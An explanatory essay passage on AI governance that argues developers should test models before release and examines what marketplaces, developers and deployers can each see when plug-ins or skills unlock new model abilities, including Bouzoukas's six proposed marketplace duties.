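A strong reason to keep most of the duty with developers is that only they and the people they invite can test a model before release, and only developers can decide to withhold it. A business that builds a product on the model can test the complete system, but by then other people also have access to the model. Developers can also give testers access that a marketplace or a customer would rarely get, such as access to the versions without safety training that Barnett and Thiergart mention.

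In a discussion of the post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, one participant objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist on the day of release, because people build better scaffolds afterwards. The response was that this is true, but companies sometimes already have internal versions specialised for a particular field and don't seem to test those either. Both points are fair, and being unable to test future scaffolds doesn't excuse a developer from testing one it already has.

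Before releasing a model, a developer has to test whether it could become dangerous with feasible tools. A hospital or bank that uses the model has to test whether its own system, including the plug-ins and permissions, is safe. A law that put the whole duty on businesses that deploy models would not cover people who install a model and a skill on their own computers and have no intention of reporting the result.

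### Who can see a new ability after release

After release, no single party has all the information needed to notice that a plug-in has unlocked a new ability.

The developer of a hosted model is in the best position to see what the model does, because tool descriptions, the model's calls, their results and the text of any skill it reads all pass through the developer's servers. In 2024, Anthropic described a possible system for catching misuse, in which a small, cheap model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model for closer analysis. With some changes, such a system could also look for users who repeatedly succeed at tasks that the model failed in testing, and identify the tools they have in common.

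A model's developer sees only what tools return to the model. If a tool reports that it has placed an order or changed a machine's settings, the developer can't easily check that it did. Customers may also have good reasons to limit how long the developer keeps their data. When people run a published model on their own computers, its developer sees nothing.

The operator of a marketplace knows who uploaded a plug-in, when it changed and how many people installed it, but usually not which model people use it with, what they ask for or whether it works. Testers could use a sudden rise in installations to decide which plug-ins to examine, but not to predict the results.

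The deployer, the business or person running the agent, knows which plug-ins it has combined and what permissions it has given them. It is also best placed to see the results in the real world. But it may not realise that a result is unusual, because it doesn't know what the model could do in the developer's tests. A deployer that wants to cause harm won't disclose the result.

### What marketplaces could have to do

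Bouzoukas (2026) proposes rules for the marketplaces in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*. He describes a finance team that installs a plug-in to reconcile invoices and gives it access to email and files. A week later, a supplier reports that someone has forwarded a confidential attachment. The team can't show which plug-in ran or what it sent, and the marketplace can't confirm who published the plug-in or whether it has changed since.

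Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace should be able to establish from its own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped. He proposes six duties:

- verify publishers and keep track of versions
- disclose in plain language what each plug-in can access and do
- restrict risky actions by default
- give users a readable record of activity
- be able to disable a plug-in quickly, so that it actually stops running
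- remove abusive plug-ins within a stated time and notify the people affected

He designed these duties to deal with malicious or careless plug-ins, and they would probably help a lot with those. They would do less to reveal a new ability, because a verified publisher can, in good faith, release a skill that makes a model more dangerous. Version tracking would at least show testers when a plug-in they had examined had changed, which makes it the easiest of the six duties to connect to retesting.

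Testers could search the access disclosures in listings for plug-ins that let a model take new kinds of action, such as making payments or operating laboratory equipment. The disclosures would miss most skills whose value lies in their instructions, because a written procedure may need no access beyond the command line that the agent already has.

Activity records have the most potential because they show what an agent did, but Bouzoukas wants them for users and for reviewers who investigate complaints. A list of actions doesn't show whether the model could already perform them. To find out, someone would have to compare the record with the developer's test results, or run the same task with and without the plug-in. Detailed records could also include the contents of emails and files, so sending them to developers would create a privacy problem.

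Stopping a plug-in helps only after someone has discovered the danger. It should work well for a tool that runs on a server its publisher or the marketplace controls, but it works poorly for a skill, because users keep their own copies and someone who wanted a dangerous skill would have no reason to delete it.

A duty to address capability overhang would need to go further. For example, a marketplace could notify developers and government testers when a skill in a sensitive field became popular or changed substantially, and the testers could then try it with current models. This would take far less work than testing every listing. However, it would miss skills shared privately, and a list of powerful skills in dangerous fields would need protection.

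Bouzoukas thinks governments could impose the duties he proposes without regulating AI models directly. Consumer protection agencies could require disclosures and activity records, and public bodies could refuse to buy agents that rely on marketplaces that lack them. In early 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was asking for advice on how to secure AI agents and measure their security, with comments due by 9 March. He wanted the resulting work to cover marketplaces as well as models. He recognises that costly certification could favour large companies, but thinks smaller marketplaces could manage basic measures like these.
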